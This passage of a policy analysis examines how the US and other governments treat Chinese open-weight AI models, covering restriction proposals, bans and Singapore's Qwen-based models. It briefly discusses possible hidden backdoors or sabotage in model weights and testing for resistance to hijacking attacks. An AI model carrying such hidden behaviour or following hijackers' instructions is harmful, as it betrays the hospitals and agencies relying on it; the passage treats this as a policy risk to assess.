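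McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and developers about open-source AI and published the results in April 2025. Of the respondents, 60% said open-source AI cost less to implement than comparable proprietary tools, while 48% said proprietary tools brought benefits sooner. The most common worry about open tools was cybersecurity. The survey covered open-source AI from every country, so it doesn't measure how much a Chinese origin deters buyers.

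Airbnb's experience shows that Qwen can handle large-scale customer support. But that experience, like Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2, provides almost no evidence of whether a model has hidden behaviour.

### Restriction, testing and American alternatives

Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the US State Department, has made one of the most detailed cases for restriction. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, he accepts that self-hosting keeps data away from China and prevents Beijing from tampering with the service. He argues that this isn't enough, because a self-hosted model still repeats the Communist Party's version of history and may be easier to hijack. He adds that code the model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

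But Remler opposes an immediate ban. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He wants the government to test Chinese models quickly, turn the results into standards for all models, and then restrict those that fail. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for CAISI to do this properly. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) also asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release.

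The restrictions could follow either of two precedents. The Kaspersky ban named one company because of the government it answers to. A January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars defined a kind of technology and banned it when supplied by any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Remler suggests that similar rules could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. A ban on using Chinese services would protect patient records without affecting hospitals that host the models themselves. A ban on hosting would prevent hospitals that can't afford their own machines from running Chinese models on American clouds.

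Those hospitals have good reason to test the models themselves, because the cloud company may not have done so. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1, but Remler found that the company now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the Chinese open-weight models it offers, and leaves evaluation to the customer. He found no public statement from Amazon or Google that either had tested any Chinese model.

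Testers have no proven way to find backdoors in a model as large as Kimi. Remler's plan is therefore weakest where it claims they can measure "the presence of backdoors" along with jailbreaks and political bias. They can measure how often a model follows a hijacker's instructions, so the hospital would learn more from a certificate about everyday security than about sabotage. Remler also writes that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That claim is harder to defend now that CAISI has found that GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried.

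Brookings opposes any restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and complains that people who cite national security usually offer little or no evidence. It compares such restrictions to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home while Chinese cars took over markets abroad. The comparison works for price and competition but is less helpful on security, because the car tariffs were never meant to stop hidden behaviour.

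Both sides agree that the United States should have better open-weight models of its own. The House chairmen want a national programme, and Brookings wants policies that let American developers of open models make money. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's focus on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A good domestic open-weight model would give the American hospital weights it can examine and a developer subject to American courts.

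### Who gains from each position

Many of the most vocal participants in this debate have a financial stake in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly lobbied American regulators about the dangers of open Chinese models, according to TechCrunch's *Making sense of the panic over Chinese AI* (2026). Both lose customers when a company like Airbnb downloads a free model instead of paying for theirs. But they also have the most detailed records of attempts to copy their models, so regulators have good reason to listen to them about copying.

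On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that people should use excellent open models wherever they come from. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run them. Hugging Face makes money from a platform where Chinese models are among the most popular, and cloud companies charge for running them. Remler notes that an industry letter defending open weights, published in July 2026, did not mention China.

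Without assuming that anyone is lying, a hospital can give more weight to claims that it or someone independent could check, such as a rate of successful hijackings, than to a vendor's general warning or a platform's general reassurance.

### What the bans cover

Most official bans in the United States began with DeepSeek's app. Texas barred it from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. At about the same time, NASA and the Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek. Officials were responding mainly to an app that sent what people typed to China, and they seldom discussed weights that an agency might run for itself.

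| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach self-hosted weights? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, February 2025 | The DeepSeek app on devices and networks run by the state's technology office | Not by its wording |
| Virginia, February 2025 | The DeepSeek app on state devices and networks | Not by its wording |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, in Pentagon systems and some contract work | Yes |
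| House chairmen's proposal, November 2026 | Chinese-developed models in all federal systems and contract work | Yes |

The defence act covers model weights because it defines banned AI by who developed it, regardless of who runs it. A Pentagon contractor would still break it by running DeepSeek's R1 offline in the United States. Contractors that use Qwen or Kimi should check whether the act's wording on other Chinese companies covers those models too. The chairmen were still asking for a government-wide ban in November 2026, which suggests that civilian agencies had no single rule.

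None of these measures applies to a private hospital that does no government work, although a state university hospital would have to follow its state's rule. Governments can also act against a domestic closed vendor, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Like the Kaspersky ban, that decision was based on what the company might do, not on anything harmful found in its product.

### Two other governments

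Unlike most American states, the Czech government distinguished between using DeepSeek's hosted products and running its open models locally. In July 2025 it banned DeepSeek's products from public administration after the country's cyber-security agency, NÚKIB, warned about the company's handling of data and its obligations to the Chinese state. The warning exempted open models such as R1 if an office could review the code and ran them locally, without any contact with DeepSeek's servers. The exemption deals with the risk to data but not the risk of hidden behaviour in the weights.

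Singapore has gone further and built on Chinese weights. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops a family of models called Sea-Lion for the languages of Southeast Asia. Earlier versions were based on American open-weight models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, which had been trained on more of the region's languages. AI Singapore had trained Qwen further on local text. American and Chinese developers are both foreign to Singapore, so it had less reason than Washington to reject a model because it was Chinese. AI Singapore also continued to offer a version based on Google's Gemma, so an agency that came to distrust one could switch to the other.
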